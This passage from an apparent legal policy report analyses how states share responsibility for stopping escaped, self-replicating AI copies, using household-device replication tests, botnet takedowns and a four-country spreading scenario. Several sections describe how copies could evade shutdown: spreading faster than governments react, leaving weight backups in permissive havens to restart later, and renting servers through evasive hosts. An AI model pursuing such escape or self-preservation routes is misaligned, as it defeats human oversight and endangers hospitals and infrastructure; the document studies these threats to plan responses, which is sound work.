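A state where copies later run has a duty that covers the harm they do there or abroad after arriving, but not their original escape, because the state had no say in how the developer secured the model. Suppose copies arrive on 1 March and disrupt a foreign port on 3 March, but the government has no reason to suspect anything until someone warns it on 10 March. The state has not breached its duty by failing to prevent the disruption at the port. If it ignores the warning and the same machines disrupt an airport in April, it may be responsible for that disruption.

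Onward harm includes the spread of copies to other countries, so warning neighbours quickly can matter as much as stopping an attack. If the number of copies doubled every three days and they never ran out of suitable machines, 100 copies would become about 100,000 in a month.

### Copies on household devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned that small models may be only months away from replicating on household devices. In their main test of spreading, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a network in four of five trials.

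The researchers had made the task easier. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they used cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, told the model to spread and left the target machines without a login. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the tests left out some security steps.

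Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. He is right that it did not show a model spreading by itself through real household devices. GLM-5.2 completed the sequence but is far too large for a television box, and the models that might fit on such devices could not complete it. The researchers agree. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and calling the results an upper bound.

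However, the test machines' lack of a login matters less than it seems. Mirai spread by trying factory passwords that owners had never changed, so many real household devices were almost as open as the test machines. The forecast also depends mainly on how fast small models improve, and governments would be unwise to wait for a real outbreak before preparing.

Such copies would probably work slowly. The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about a thousand words an hour. A slow system can still do harm if it runs day and night on enough devices and nobody is looking for it.

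The important legal change is that most links to other states disappear. There is no host state in the usual sense, because there is no paying customer or data centre, and no provider state, because there is no cloud company. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot switch the copies off. The developer's home state may still have useful knowledge to share, but only the state where the device is located has direct power over the copy.

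That government would have to deal with households instead of one data centre, probably through their internet providers. Germany did something similar in December 2024, after its cyber security agency found malware called BadBox on about 30,000 devices, including digital picture frames and media players. The agency used its powers under German law to have large internet providers redirect the devices' traffic away from the criminals' servers. Redirecting traffic would not disable an AI copy that needs no outside server, but the provider could cut off the connection or tell the customer which device to unplug.

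### What does a poor state owe?

Unlike Germany, many countries have no well-staffed agency for this work. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that a state with a developed economy and strong institutions must take more care than one without them. It still expects a minimal degree of vigilance from every government, including some monitoring of hazardous activities. A state's economic level, it says, cannot release it from the obligation altogether.

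The ICJ took the same approach to climate change. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it might not breach its duty if it fails to take preventive measures. But limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and the standard rises as a state grows richer. The judges also refused to sort countries simply into developed and developing, so a middle-income country with a good technical agency could owe more than others with similar average incomes.

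According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN accepts that developing countries may be unable to implement the cyber norms until they acquire adequate capacity. A government with only a handful of specialists might only have to take a few inexpensive steps: keep a contact address that someone checks, pass on warnings, order internet providers to disconnect the machines doing the most damage, and ask for help with the rest. It would not have to analyse an unfamiliar AI system or visit thousands of homes.

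The UN experts' report states only that a government without enough capacity "may consider" seeking help from other states or private companies. Article 4 of the 2001 articles requires the states concerned to seek help from international organisations when necessary. A poor state can almost always ask for help, so failing to ask may be the easiest breach to establish against it.

Costa Rica asked for help when ransomware crippled its finance ministry and other public bodies in 2022. The government declared a national emergency, and Spain and the United States were among those that helped. Foreign specialists given access to government systems could use it to spy, and the UN experts warn helpers not to exploit their access. A state could reasonably turn down a rival's offer, as long as it looked for help elsewhere.

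### What botnet removals show

Governments have already cleaned up thousands of infected machines at once. Police have worked across borders to remove several botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals or spies control as a group.

One of the largest operations was against Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, including ransomware. In January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over its servers. American officials counted about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, including more than 45,000 in the United States. Dutch police used a legal power to hack into computers during serious criminal investigations. Officers then used Emotet's servers to send the infected machines an update that uninstalled the malware that April.

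Foreign officers replaced the malware on those servers, but they worked with the FBI, so the American authorities cooperated when the operation reached American computers. It is less clear that every other country with infected machines agreed. Emotet returned in November 2021, so even a successful removal may have to be repeated.

The removal of the PlugX malware is a better model for consent, because each government could decide whether to clean the machines on its own territory. Chinese state-backed hackers had used PlugX to spy on governments, businesses and dissidents. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected machines, and by July 2024 French police had taken control of the infrastructure, according to Courthouse News. The police and the FBI could then send PlugX a command to delete itself.

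In the United States, the FBI acted under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. By the time the last one expired in January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The owners were typically unaware of the infection, and the FBI told them only afterwards, through their internet providers. The FBI said early publicity could have let the hackers change the malware, according to The Stack.

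In France, the Paris prosecutor's office and a police cyber unit ran the investigation. *DOJ confirms FBI operation that mass-deleted Chinese malware* (2025) gives the prosecutors' figure of 3,000 infected devices in the country. More than twenty countries responded to Sekoia's call for help, though it is unclear how many removed the malware. Malta, with about half a million people, was among the countries where the clean-up took place, so a small state can evidently take part when someone else has built and tested the tool.

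However, CyberScoop reports that the French investigation identified several million infected devices, so the American removals covered well under 1% of the total. Devices in a country that does not take part may stay infected for years.

Both removals also depended on central servers, which an AI system may not have. Emotet and PlugX took instructions from such servers, so police could send a command to many machines at once. A self-sufficient copy would not need outside instructions. Zhou and Freeman add that, unlike ordinary malware, it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, so a method that removed it from one kind of device might not work on the next. Police would then have to find and disable the copies machine by machine, and poor states would struggle most with this. The operations are good evidence that governments can cooperate with consent, but weaker evidence that they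 could remove a self-sufficient AI system.

### Is it fair to the states that created none of the risk?

A country may have no AI companies and earn nothing from the industry, yet have to use its few specialists to deal with copies of a system developed on another continent. If copies spread through cheap household devices, the work could be heaviest where people keep old, insecure devices the longest. The Commission expected the operator of a dangerous activity to pay for prevention to the extent that it is responsible for the operation, but an escaped copy may have no operator.

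The usual reply is that the duty requires only what is feasible. A government that passed on the warnings, disconnected what it could and asked for help has probably met it, even if thousands of copies remain. If so, it would not have to compensate other states for the damage those copies did.

This answers the fear of unfair blame well, but it does not give the country money or experts. The 2001 articles require the state of origin and the states likely to be affected to cooperate, but the commentary only encourages other states to help. Under norm 13(h) of the UN's cyber norms, states should respond to appropriate requests when an attack hits another state's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or power supply, but this is also voluntary. A poor state may therefore have a duty to request help from states that are free to refuse.

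The law on climate change has a similar gap. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) concludes that the ICJ gave more practical weight to what states can do now and left the role of historical responsibility unclear. Under that approach, the United States and China would owe more on AI because they have the money and expertise, not because their companies created the danger.

If the home state owes reparation because its inadequate supervision led to the escape, the poor state could claim the cost of the clean-up as part of it. If the home state took proper care, the poor state may have to pay that cost itself.

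## How is the duty divided when several states hold part of the system?

Under international law, a developer's home state, a host state and a state where copies run can all have a duty to prevent harm from the same AI system at the same time. Each state must take the reasonable steps open to it, and another state's failure to act does not excuse its own.

### Several states can owe the duty at once

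The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) covers concurrent jurisdiction in a single sentence. If more than one state has jurisdiction over a hazardous activity, they must comply with the articles "individually and, when appropriate, jointly". The Commission mainly had in mind waters near a coast, where the coastal state and a ship's flag state each have some authority over the ship. It did not explain when joint action is appropriate.

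Both states can owe the duty even though the territorial state has priority, if that priority applies only when the two states cannot both use their powers. Suppose an American cloud company runs a server in Finland. The United States can order the company to suspend an account, and Finland can order the data centre to cut the connection. The company and the data centre can both comply, so both states still owe the duty. But if a Finnish court has ordered the company to keep the machine running as evidence, that order conflicts with the American one, and Finland's should prevail. The United States would then have to look for other steps, such as warning the states under attack.

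The duty passes entirely from one state to another only in narrow cases. Besides the foreign ship in coastal waters, the Commission mentioned a brief intervention, in which one state takes effective control of events under another's jurisdiction. If an American cyber unit seized a server in India and locked out the Indian authorities, the United States would have to meet the duty for that server, provided India could show it had lost its authority there.

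Article 47 of the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility applies after a breach. If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold any of them to account, but it may not collect more than it lost. In 1992, the ICJ let Nauru proceed with a claim against Australia alone over phosphate mining that had ruined much of the Pacific island. Australia had held authority over Nauru jointly with Britain and New Zealand, and argued that the claim could not go ahead without them. Australia later settled, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

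Article 47 will rarely apply to states dealing with an escaped AI system, because they will not usually have acted together. If the United States fails to supervise a developer and India ignores a warning about a server, each has committed a separate breach. Under the general rule, each state then answers for its own conduct under its own obligations, as Albania did in *Corfu Channel*.

Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, proposed fuller rules for separate breaches that lead to the same harm. States would share responsibility when their breaches contribute to an injury that can't be divided between them. Sometimes either state could have prevented the harm by itself. In 2011, for example, a boat with 72 people on board ran out of fuel on its way to the Italian island of Lampedusa and washed ashore 16 days later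 with 11 survivors. Italy and Malta both had boats in the area and had received distress signals, so each was arguably responsible for failing to attempt a rescue. In other cases the harm occurs only when several causes combine. In *Corfu Channel*, the ships would have been safe if there had been no mines or if they had been warned.

Each state can be responsible for breaking a different rule. *Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010) concerned a young Russian woman who died in Cyprus and had probably been a victim of trafficking. The European Court of Human Rights found that Cyprus had failed to protect her and that Russia had failed to investigate how traffickers had recruited her. In an AI case, the home state might similarly be responsible for supervising the developer poorly, and a state where copies of the system run might be responsible for ignoring a warning.

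A state that broke no obligation shares no responsibility under these principles, even if the attack came from its territory. One state's breach also does not put the others in breach. Nollkaemper and colleagues contrast ordinary duties with a few that states can only meet or break together, such as the promise by the European Union, its members and Iceland to cut their combined emissions by 20% by 2020. The duty of prevention requires an effort from each state rather than a common result, so Finland can fully meet its duty even if India ignores its own.

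The *Guiding Principles* are a scholarly text and do not separate existing law from proposals. Principle 9, for example, would require each responsible state to ensure that the others end their breaches, which goes beyond the Commission's articles. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), a reply to the principles, criticises them mainly for making an already complex subject more complex. Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, criticised them from the perspective of third-world approaches to international law. The basic point that several states can each owe a duty over the same danger does not depend on the principles.

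### When each state's share is small

Copies of an AI system might spread so widely that no single country's share of the harm looks serious. The ICJ faced an extreme version of this problem in its 2025 opinion on climate change, because every state emits greenhouse gases. Some governments argued that the ordinary rules of responsibility were difficult or even impossible to apply to so many contributors.

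The judges rejected that argument. A state can owe a duty to prevent significant harm even if its own emissions would be insignificant in isolation and its share of the responsibility is hard to identify. It must consider how the activities under its jurisdiction add to those of other states. An injured state may also bring a claim against one contributor without involving the rest. It must show that the contributor breached an obligation and, if it wants compensation, that there is "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage.

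This reasoning would help a country under attack from servers in a dozen others. The ICJ added up the contributions when it assessed the risk of significant harm, which the *Tallinn Manual* does not do. If courts took the ICJ's approach to AI, a government could not ignore ten machines on its territory just because a thousand elsewhere were attacking the same foreign hospital.

The attack might also use more machines than it needs, so removing those ten would make no difference. Nollkaemper and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which pollution from 15 states is enough to wipe out a species and five more states also pollute. They would hold all 20 responsible if each had broken an obligation, since a state should not escape responsibility merely because others have already done enough damage.

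The climate opinion is an imperfect precedent for AI because it is advisory and concerns the environment. The judges also relied on scientists' ability to calculate each country's total emissions, and nobody keeps comparable records of AI copies. Every government knows that its country emits greenhouse gases, but it may not know that AI copies are running on its territory. The opinion makes it harder for a state to argue that its contribution is too small to matter, but it does not help an affected state prove that the host government knew about the copies.

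The judges also found that states have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. States do not have to sign a treaty, but they must try in good faith to agree on collective action, with some choice of methods. It is uncertain whether an equally broad duty applies to AI. Such a duty would matter most for tasks that no government can do well alone, such as tracing copies of a system through several countries or disconnecting them all at the same time.

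### Three ways to divide the work

These rules require each state to act but do not specify who should organise the response. States could divide the work in at least three ways.

**Each state is responsible for its own part.** The home state would supervise the developer, the host state would deal with the rented server, and every other state would remove the copies on its own territory. This division is the closest to present law. It requires no agreement about which state is in charge, and it stays within the limits on enforcement abroad.

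The main weakness of making each state responsible only for its own territory is that nobody is responsible for the whole system. Every government might do a reasonable job at home while copies of the system keep moving between countries. If Finland removes the copies from its machines on Monday and India does so on Thursday, copies in India have three days to return to Finland. A government that finds a copy may also switch it off immediately and destroy the evidence that would have led investigators to the next one.

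**The state best placed at each moment leads.** Before release, this would usually be the developer's home state. While an agent runs on a rented server, it might be the host state or the cloud company's home state. Once copies have spread, it might be whichever country has the best technical team. The advantage is that the work would go to a government able to do it. Existing law already leans this way, because it requires more of states with more capacity.

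The best-placed state is difficult to identify in time. Governments may not know where the copies are, and it may become obvious only afterwards which state was best placed. Nobody has the authority to appoint one, and each government has a reason to claim that another is better placed. The approach could also discourage countries from building skilled teams, since a country with such a team would receive most of the work.

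**The state that created the risk leads, and the others assist.** This arrangement is appealing partly because it is fair. A country that earns money from an AI industry would carry more of the burden than one that merely has insecure machines, and it would have a reason to prevent escapes in the first place. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* gives some legal support for focusing on when the risk is created. She argues that a state can be responsible before anyone uses a military AI system if it fails to ensure that developers design the system to comply with the state's obligations. Her paper covers systems that states build or buy for their own forces, but she considers many of her arguments relevant to how states regulate AI more broadly.

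However, it is often unclear which state created the risk. One company may train a model, another may modify it, and a person in a third country may tell it to attack. The state that created the risk may also have little power left by the time a state is needed to lead the response, especially if the model's weights are public.

Only the division by parts describes a legal duty that states already have. The other two are better understood as ways of organising that work. It makes sense for the risk-creating state to lead before release, when it can reach both the company and the model. After copies have spread, it is more practical for the best-placed state to lead, but only if governments agree on this beforehand. The other states would keep their own duties in both cases.

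### The four-country chain without permission

Suppose the chain that Air and colleagues demonstrated had happened without permission. Someone in the United States rents the Canadian machine, starts a Chinese company's published model there and tells it to spread. As in the test, copies reach the United States, then Finland, then India in less than three hours.

No court has decided such a case, so the table and analysis below are this report's own application of the legal tests, not settled law. In the table, "control" means what a government can direct in practice. The table includes capacity to influence, the ICJ's test for the duty to prevent genocide, only for comparison.

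| Moment | State | Territory | Jurisdiction | Control | Capacity to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | China | Training and publication of the model | The developer | The weights, until publication | High before publication, low afterwards |
| Before the start | United States | The person planning the attack; one future target | That person; the target's owner | The person, if officials know of the plan | High over the person |
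| Before the start | Canada | The rented machine | The data centre and the rental | The rented machine | High: can require checks on customers |
| Before the start | Finland and India | One future target each | The target's owner | The target's security | Almost none over the attacker |
| While copies spread | China | None | The developer | None | Low: technical advice |
| While copies spread | United States | The person; the second machine | The person; the machine's owner | The person; the second machine | High until the Finnish copy works |
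| While copies spread | Canada | The first machine | The data centre and the rental | The first machine | High until the American copy works |
| While copies spread | Finland and India | One machine each | The machine's owner | Their own machine | High over the next break-in from that machine |
| Afterwards | China | None | The developer | None | Some: can make the developer share what it knows |
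| Afterwards | United States | The person; one copy | The person; the machine's owner | The person; its own copy | Some: evidence from the person |
| Afterwards | Canada | The first machine | The data centre and the rental | The first machine | Some: rental records |
| Afterwards | Finland and India | One copy each | The machine's owner | Their own copy | Little beyond their own copy |

Each of the four countries that host a machine has territory, jurisdiction and control over it, so every test gives the same result. Under the Corfu Channel rule, each country then owes care to the next one attacked. Canada, where the first machine is, owes it to the United States, the United States to Finland, Finland to India, and India to whichever country the last copy attacks next. The United States, Finland and India are therefore both victims and sources. The United States also owes care to Finland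 and India because the person who started the chain was on American territory.

The tests conflict most over China, which has jurisdiction over the developer but none of the machines on its territory. The result depends on whether the relevant activity is publishing the model or carrying out the attack. The model was published in China, which may have had to make the company test for self-replication first, but China has almost no connection to the attack. The more convincing view is that China's duty to prevent such attacks mostly concerned the decision to publish, and that afterwards it could do little more than share knowledge. The position of foreign suppliers under liability law is similarly unclear. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives false advice,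 the local company's liability is relatively clear, but the American supplier's is unsettled.

The tests also point to different states before the attack begins. The territorial test points to Canada, where the machine is, while the test of capacity to influence points to the United States, where the person is. Canada can switch off the machine while the United States arrests the person, and neither action interferes with the other. If one state had to lead because it created the risk, one could reasonably argue for either China or the United States.

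Having the best-placed state lead would be even harder while the copies spread. Canada could stop the chain by itself only until the American copy was working. The lead would then pass to the United States, Finland and India in turn, within one afternoon. The home state of the cloud company that provided the American and Finnish machines might have been able to stop both with one order, even if it was not one of the five countries.

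Before the attack began, no government had both the knowledge and the power to prevent it. The person in the United States knew the plan, but American officials did not. Canada could have switched off the machine, but the rental looked ordinary. China might have known from tests that the model could copy itself, but its best chance to act had passed once the model was published.

While the copies were spreading, each government had power over at least one machine but probably did not know that anything was wrong. Each could act only later, once it learned that a particular machine was affected. Suppose a Finnish company discovers the intruder after ten days and tells the authorities. Finland can now disconnect its copy, and it may learn from the company's records that the attack came from the United States and continued to India. Finland should warn both countries. Once India receives the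 address, it can deal with its copy too, but no state ever has both the knowledge and the power to deal with the whole chain.

On these facts, probably no state breached a duty to stop the copies while they were spreading. A timely shutdown in Canada, the United States or Finland would have protected India, but those countries are not responsible for the break-in there if none of them had reason to know about it. An affected state would have a stronger claim if it could point to an earlier failure, such as a Canadian regulator ignoring repeated complaints about the same customer.

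A warning to Canada during the attack could change the result, depending on when it came. If it came after 20 minutes, switching off the first machine might have prevented all three break-ins. After 90 minutes, the American copy would probably have been working, and switching off the first machine would have protected neither Finland nor India. Few governments could reasonably act within 20 minutes unless they already had an emergency contact and a legal power to disconnect machines, so Canada's preparations would matter more than its conduct that afternoon.

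### If everyone owes the duty, will anyone act?

A critic could reply that if every state owes the duty, none will perform it. Several governments knew about the danger to the boat off Libya, for example, and each could hope that another would send a ship. Governments could behave the same way when copies of an AI system are running in many countries, especially if the first to investigate is likely to pay for most of the work.

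Another state's failure to act is not a legal defence for waiting. The objection is also less serious than it first appears in the four-country chain, because the five states do not all owe the same task. A specific warning can turn the general duty into a particular task for one government. For example, only India can normally send police to the machine in India, so if it receives the address and does nothing, it cannot plausibly say that it expected Canada to act.

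The objection is much stronger for work that belongs to no single territory. Somebody has to trace the whole chain, find out how the model spreads, build a tool to detect it and choose a time for a joint shutdown. Each of the five governments could do part of this, and none would clearly be in breach just by not volunteering to lead. A duty to cooperate would require them to answer one another and look for a plan in good faith, but it would not settle which of them should lead.

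Courts may not put much pressure on states either. Nollkaemper observes in *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility* that international courts become less suited to these disputes as the law allows for more shared responsibility. The ICJ, for instance, can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, so an affected state might be able to sue one contributor but not the others. A government may therefore reasonably expect that no judge will examine its part in the failure.

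The Commission recognised in its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* that serious harm can occur even when governments meet their duties. All five governments in the chain could have sensible rules, answer every warning promptly and still be too slow for a system that can copy itself again in less than an hour. Naming one responsible state would not solve that problem, because that state could not lawfully switch off most of the machines without the others' help.

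## What happens when copies move to a permissive jurisdiction?

A permissive jurisdiction is a place where copies of an AI system can keep running because the authorities are unwilling or unable to stop them, or because there are no authorities. In each case, a different part of the legal test fails and other governments have different options.

### Unwilling, unable or absent

Suppose a government receives the addresses of 50 machines on its territory that are attacking foreign hospitals. Its police could disconnect them all by the evening, but it does nothing. Under the Corfu Channel rule this is the easiest breach to establish, because the machines are on the state's territory, and the state knows about the attacks and can stop them. The links based on jurisdiction help little if the machines belong to a local firm that the government protects, because neither the home state nor the provider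 state can order that firm to act.

A state may lack the means to act against copies on its territory, even after somebody warns it about them. Because the standard of care depends on capacity, that state may do very little and still not breach its duty. The affected state may then have nobody to hold responsible. But a state that refuses a tested removal tool and does not look for help elsewhere starts to look unwilling rather than unable.

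Places with no effective authority vary more. In disputed territory, physical control still identifies a responsible state even where legal title may be a poor guide, as the ICJ held in *Namibia*. Two states may also have duties at once. *Ilaşcu v. Moldova and Russia* (2004) concerned four men detained in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. The European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible because the region survived under Russia's decisive influence. Moldova had lost control there but still had to take whatever diplomatic, economic and legal steps it could. *Ilaşcu* was a human rights case, so it applies only by analogy to a data centre in such a region.

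No state has territory on the high seas or in orbit, so the Corfu Channel rule hardly applies there. A state usually still has jurisdiction, because ships fall under their flag state and satellites under the state that registered them. The 2001 articles on prevention can therefore apply to a server on a ship if it causes harm in another state. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) points out that the articles do not cover harm to the high seas. That omission matters less for AI, since a copy on a ship would normally attack computers on land.

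In 2000 a company called HavenCo made an early attempt to build a haven at sea. It rented out servers on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants call it an independent state. HavenCo promised to host almost anything, but it relied on fuel brought by boat and on network links to the shore. It attracted few customers and went offline in 2008.

When an AI system runs on a network of volunteers' computers, each computer is still in some country, so territory identifies a state for each one. Petals, a research project from 2022, lets people jointly run a model with 176 billion parameters, with each person's computer holding a few of its layers. A government may not know that a resident is hosting part of a model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can enforce a shutdown across an open network once self-copying agents have spread through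 it. That seems right for the whole population of copies, but each state can still disconnect the machines it finds.

### Why lax law is no defence, and why the gap remains

A permissive state cannot defend itself by saying that its own law allows the copies. Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, international law governs whether a state's conduct is internationally wrongful, even if domestic law permits it. Under Article 32, a state also may not use its domestic law to avoid the consequences of a breach, such as making reparation.

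But losing this defence does not make a state liable. The affected state must still show what reasonable care required, and governments disagree about both that standard and whether a binding duty exists online at all. The affected state must also show that the other state knew, or should have known, about the copies. An unwilling government can make this knowledge harder to prove by leaving warnings unanswered and disputing the technical evidence.

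Even a state with a strong case may have no court that can hear it. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Other states could sue China, Russia or the United States there only under a particular treaty or with that country's agreement.

Companies and individuals cannot bring cases to the ICJ, and state immunity normally prevents national courts from judging another state. Many countries make an exception for injury or damage on their own territory, but its scope varies widely, as Patro explains on Völkerrechtsblog. American courts require the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and *Doe v. Ethiopia* failed in 2017 because the Ethiopian government had wiretapped from abroad. British courts have been more generous to claimants and denied immunity to Saudi Arabia and Bahrain in spyware cases. Canada, Argentina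 and Israel consider only where the damage occurred, but Patro found no case applying their rule to a cyber attack.

Those lawsuits concerned a government's alleged actions. A hospital suing a state for failing to stop someone else's AI system would have a harder case, because the failure took place on that state's territory and the hospital would have to prove what officials knew. Patro suggests copying the dispute clause of the UN Cybercrime Convention, which leads from negotiation to arbitration and then to the ICJ. But that clause lets states opt out when they join, and those most likely to shelter copies would have good reason to do so.

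### What existing havens show

Criminals can already rent servers from "bulletproof" hosting firms, which advertise that they won't act on complaints. In October 2026 American authorities seized the domain of one such firm, Virtualine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes how Virtualine kept hosting a forum that sold sexual images of children even after police in Germany, Canada and Australia complained.

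In March 2026 Virtualine had also advertised a "protection plan" for customers who attracted the police. After an official request, it would move the customer to a shell company with no visible link to Virtualine and turn the server back on. An AI system on such a server would be hard to target with a legal notice, because a warning that names one company and address is out of date as soon as both change. The host state can then say it was never notified of the new ones.

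The seizure only partly worked. When prosecutors announced it, Virtualine was still hosting a newer site for the same customer. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, wrote that a domain seizure disrupts how customers find a service but does not by itself show that the operator has stopped (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). The public record does not show where all the servers were or whether anyone warned the governments concerned. Virtualine is therefore good evidence of a private haven, but it does not prove that a state breached its duty.

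Russia is a better example of an unwilling state. Messieh (2024), in *Take the bribe but watch your back*, argues that the Kremlin runs a protection racket for cybercriminals and that, to preserve it, the Kremlin jailed a security officer for taking their bribes. Russia can evidently act when it wants to. In January 2022 its security service arrested alleged members of the REvil ransomware group at the United States' request. In April 2025 Russian police arrested the founders of the hosting firm Aeza over a drug marketplace it had allegedly hosted.

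Western governments have mostly responded with sanctions. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, another Russian host. The British foreign secretary, David Lammy, said that cybercriminals "run rampant" from within Russia (The Moscow Times, 2025). In November the same three countries sanctioned the firm Media Land, and Britain barred its businesses from providing hosting or technical support to Aeza (Reuters, *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links*, 2025).

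Aeza, which the United States had sanctioned earlier in 2025, shows how a host can adapt. Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups* reports that officials accused it of changing its brand and moving its infrastructure through front companies, with help from firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The United States then sanctioned some of those helpers, including a Belgrade company listed in the Federal Register (2025). A haven that needs partners in other countries is vulnerable because those countries can act against the partners.

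Governments have also arrested suspects who travel abroad. Japanese police detained an alleged developer for the ransomware group Qilin while he was on holiday in Osaka in May 2026, and Japan extradited him to Germany in October (The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026)). The United States had three other Russians accused of cybercrime extradited between June and September, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). But Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes arrests of Russian hackers abroad as relatively rare. The threat of arrest would have even less effect on copies with no human operator, because there might be nobody to arrest. A government could still sanction a firm that knowingly hosted them.

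### Would developers move too?

Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that differences between national AI rules let companies exploit permissive jurisdictions while reaching stricter markets through intermediaries. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of a company that has done it. The European Union's AI Act makes moving less attractive because it applies to foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU. Large developers also need chips, electricity, investors and specialist staff, which most small countries cannot supply.

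A country can also regulate AI development lightly without tolerating harmful copies. The United States, the article's example of a deregulating country, has the police and technical staff to shut down a reported copy quickly. A country with a strict AI law but no such staff might leave the same copy running for months.

When a developer relocates, it chooses its new home state, which gains an industry and takes on the duty to supervise it. The old home state can set conditions before the company leaves, such as requiring a licence to export the weights. The United States issued such a rule for the most advanced unpublished models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. When copies arrive uninvited, the receiving state has no agreement with anyone and gains nothing from their presence.

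An agent that rents its own server falls between these cases. No developer chose the country, but a local firm accepted the payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) warns that agents able to switch providers and pay through open financial networks would weaken rules tied to a place or a company. It suggests watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power. That could help in states willing to monitor them, but an agent could still rent from a host like Virtualine.

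Chesterman proposed an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to help enforce red lines on uncontainable AI. Such an agency might help states that are unable to act, but an unwilling state could refuse to join.

### How far can copies spread?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but that running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, so national borders do little to slow the transfer.

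The harder part of moving a large model is finding suitable chips in the new jurisdiction. Most are in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, largely in big data centres whose owners have a strong incentive to detect unauthorised use. Copies are therefore more likely to run in states with some ability to act. But according to Barnett, smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

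Small models face much weaker limits. If a model can run on the television boxes that Zhou and Freeman tested, it can run almost anywhere with electricity and an internet connection, including countries with no technical police. For now, then, less capable copies could spread most widely. That may change soon. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and some of that progress will go into making small models better.

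A large model could also benefit from a permissive jurisdiction without running there. Storing the weights takes only ordinary disks, so a copy could leave a backup in a country that ignores complaints and restart from it after the copies running elsewhere were removed. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, so even a government that cooperated fully could not prove to other states that no backup remained.

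### What may other states do without consent?

An affected state can disconnect its own machines or block traffic at its border without anyone's permission. If that is not enough, its further options depend on why the copies are still running.

| Response | State unwilling to act | State unable to act | No effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | May fail, but shows that the state knew | Most useful with an offer of help | Goes to the flag state, the state of registry or whoever controls the area |
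| Sanctions | Can hurt hosts that need foreign suppliers | Little use | Can reach suppliers on land |
| Countermeasures | Possible if the state is in breach | Not if the state did what it reasonably could | Only against a state that is in breach |
| Necessity | Only in an extreme case | Only in an extreme case | Needed only if the action would infringe some state's rights |

Requests work well between governments that cooperate. For example, Dutch police seized an Italian internet provider's server at the request of the United States (CircleID, *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*). A state can sanction a private host without proving that the host's government broke the law. Lawyers usually treat such sanctions as retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation.

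The rules for countermeasures are stricter because countermeasures would otherwise be unlawful. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply. It must normally also announce its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before doing so. Countermeasures must be proportionate, may not involve force, and should be reversible where possible. Disconnecting a copy is therefore easier to defend than deleting it. Removing the copies also fits awkwardly with the purpose of countermeasures, which is to press a state into doing its duty, because the injured state would be carrying out that duty itself.

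Governments disagree about whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures to help an injured one. In 2019, Estonia said this was allowed and France said it was not. The disagreement matters for a small country under attack because it may have no cyber unit of its own.

Necessity is the only one of these pleas that can excuse a state for infringing the rights of another state that has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state might meet that test if it acted against copies that were about to cut the power to its hospitals, but almost certainly not if the copies were stealing commercial data.

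The Commission's example of necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that ran aground off England in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no government protested. But the ship lay in international waters, so the case is a better precedent for a server at sea than for one in a foreign city. The ICJ has applied the test strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity over a dam project on the Danube, partly because the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain.

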